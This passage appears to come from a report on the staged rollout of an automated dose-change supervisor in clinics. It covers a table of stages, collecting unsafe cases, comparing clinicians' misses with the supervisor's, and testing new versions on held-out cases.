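| 1 | Monitors only | Decide on every dose change before seeing the verdict | At most 20 misses in 300 unsafe cases; all fault tests passed |
| 2 | One control among several | Review every dose change that the supervisor allows | 3,000 unsafe cases; fewer misses than clinicians; fallback deadlines met in outage drills |
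| 3 | Replaces review of routine dose changes | Decide fallback cases; read a sample of the rest | To stay at this stage: regular test cases passed and no unexplained rise in harm |

The first stage is the best time to collect cases, because clinicians are already judging every proposal and have not seen the supervisor's verdict. One clinic would need about five and a half months to reach 300 unsafe cases, and ten clinics could reach 3,000 in the same time. A panel of specialists would have to settle disagreements. It should also read a random sample of the changes that the clinician and the supervisor both approved, since they may have missed the same error.

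Counting clinicians' and the supervisor's misses on the same cases shows which patients would gain and which would lose if the supervisor took over. Suppose that, of 3,000 unsafe changes, clinicians miss 600 and the supervisor misses 150, with 30 missed by both. If the supervisor replaced the clinicians, it would catch 570 of the changes they miss, but it would also miss 120 that they catch. If most of those 120 involved patients with kidney disease, the manufacturer could keep clinician review for patients with that condition and let the supervisor replace it for everyone else.

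A new version of the supervisor would need new evidence. The manufacturer can run the stored cases through it overnight, but a good score is weak evidence if engineers used those cases to improve it. If the manufacturer kept a third of the cases hidden from the engineers, it would have 1,000 for testing, enough to show a miss rate below 0.3% if the new version misses none.
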